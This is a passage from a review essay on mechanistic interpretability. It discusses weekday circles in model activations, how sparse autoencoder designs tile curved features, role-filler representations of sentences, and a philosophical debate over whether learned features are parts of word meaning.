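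The space between the days may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them to be small. Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

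They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. When they moved activations around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

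The weekday circle therefore seems to be seven separate states arranged in a circle. The arrangement is still real, and Engels and colleagues' definition doesn't require the points between the days to mean anything. But having only seven states weakens the case against single directions, because one unit per day could describe them quite well. On a circle of radius 1, a unit pointing towards Wednesday would receive an input of 1 for Wednesday and about 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday. A threshold of 0.7 would make it respond only to Wednesday.

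Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this kind of solution tiling, because each unit covers one patch of a curved shape. An autoencoder could instead use a small, fixed group of units that together span the whole shape. They found that autoencoders mix the two in practice, so the shape is hard to see in any single unit. They suggest that dictionaries differ between runs partly because there are many ways to tile the same curve. Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment with features in a plane supports this explanation.

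Bhalla and colleagues propose treating whole geometric objects as the units. Continuous properties such as colour would test this proposal better than weekdays, which are discrete. If the model ignored the shades between a few basic colours, as it seems to ignore the space between days, a list of single directions would be enough for colour too.

### What an autoencoder's design takes for granted

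In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that the shape of the features determines which autoencoder can find them. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a feature only if such a boundary separates that feature from the others.

A TopK unit is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the region where it is active depends on the angle of the activation vector. This lets it separate some features that no flat boundary could. But a fixed k is a poor fit if some features need one dimension and others need several. ReLU and JumpReLU can adapt to this because the number of active units can vary between inputs.

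Neither kind of design can separate features in certain arrangements. Suppose three features lie along the same direction at lengths 1, 2 and 3. Any flat boundary that puts the middle one on the active side also puts at least one of the others there, and all three have the same angle, so angle cannot distinguish them. Hindupur and colleagues designed a new autoencoder, SpaDE, to handle features with curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and report that it finds concepts the other designs miss.

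Trying to discover a model's features without assumptions is therefore circular, because choosing the right autoencoder requires knowing how the features are arranged, which is what the autoencoder was supposed to reveal. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using findings from other experiments, such as the weekday circles, and then checking whether the new units predict the effects of interventions. The argument would be much weaker if designs with different assumptions consistently found the same features in the same activations. But in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with equally common features, the designs found different features, and only TopK succeeded.

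### Roles and fillers

A list of active features leaves out how they fit together. "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so a representation that only added up the words would be the same for both. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models combine each word, called a filler, with its position in the sentence, called a role. The representation is

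Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where ⊗ multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. Let "actor" be (1, 2), "chef" be (3, 1), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). The first sentence, ignoring the verb, becomes a table with (1, 2) in its first column and (3, 1) in its second. Swapping the words swaps the columns.

On this account, a sparse autoencoder would find a unit for each pair, such as "actor as subject". Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on sentences made from 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted a role-filler model to the activations of six language and embedding models, then calculated an autoencoder's weights from the role-filler model instead of training one. The calculated autoencoders explained 92% to 99% of the variation in the activations. Between 95% and almost 100% of the time, their units were more active when the matching pair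 was present. Ordinary TopK autoencoders scored 73% to 98% on that test, but their training did not specify which pairs to find.

Role-filler models also predicted how a language model's activations would change when one subject replaced another. Adding the predicted change to the activations had almost exactly the same effect on the language model's answers as copying in the activations from the sentence with the other subject.

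If this is right, "actor as subject" and "actor as object" are not separate basic units, since they share a filler. But a good fit alone can't show that. In the replacement experiment, each filler had 128 numbers, enough for all 82 words to have independent vectors. The fitted model could then give every word-role pair its own arbitrary direction, which would amount to an ordinary list of features. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and McCoy left some pairs out of the training data and found that the fitted model still worked on them, whereas an ordinary list of features could not predict unseen pairs.

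So far, the sentences all have the same structure, and the researchers specified the roles by hand. If the account failed to predict unseen pairs in more varied sentences, that would be evidence against it.

### Are features parts of meaning?

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks what these units imply about meaning. Holism is the view that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. Sparse autoencoders suggest a rival view, in which the meaning of "king" is a combination of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

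Grindrod argues that rebuilding an activation vector from features doesn't establish the rival picture. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many words would share columns. We could reassemble any word from its columns, but no column would be part of a word's meaning.

Unlike strips of paper, learned features often have recognisable meanings, so Grindrod examines those meanings. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, four features contribute noticeably to the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The strongest responds to forms of "grow", which leaves little for the others to add. Larger dictionaries have more features than there are words, so training them need not produce a basic vocabulary. Grindrod concludes that features are something like extra words, with their own places in the same network of similarities, rather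 than the ingredients of word meanings.

Dividing meanings into parts also faces an older problem, which Grindrod takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the other part should be a possible meaning by itself. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours already seems to imply being coloured. The problem is stranger still when features vary in strength, because it is unclear what "king" would mean with half as much "royal".

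A defender of the rival picture can answer that today's dictionaries are the wrong place to look, because their training rewards sparsity rather than generality. Leask and colleagues broke the direction for Albert Einstein into more general parts, such as "scientists" and "German". Grindrod accepts that better designs might help, but isn't convinced by a sample of features from a Matryoshka autoencoder, where one of the most general features was about a technique for compiling computer code.

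Holism has its own difficulty, because it is unclear how features could form a network of separate points when there are infinitely many directions between any two. Grindrod replies that nothing meaningful lies halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. The weekday results fit that reply, but colours and words that apply by degrees, such as "tall", may not. A small set of general features that stayed the same across dictionary sizes, and from which researchers could rebuild most word meanings, would be strong evidence for the rival view.
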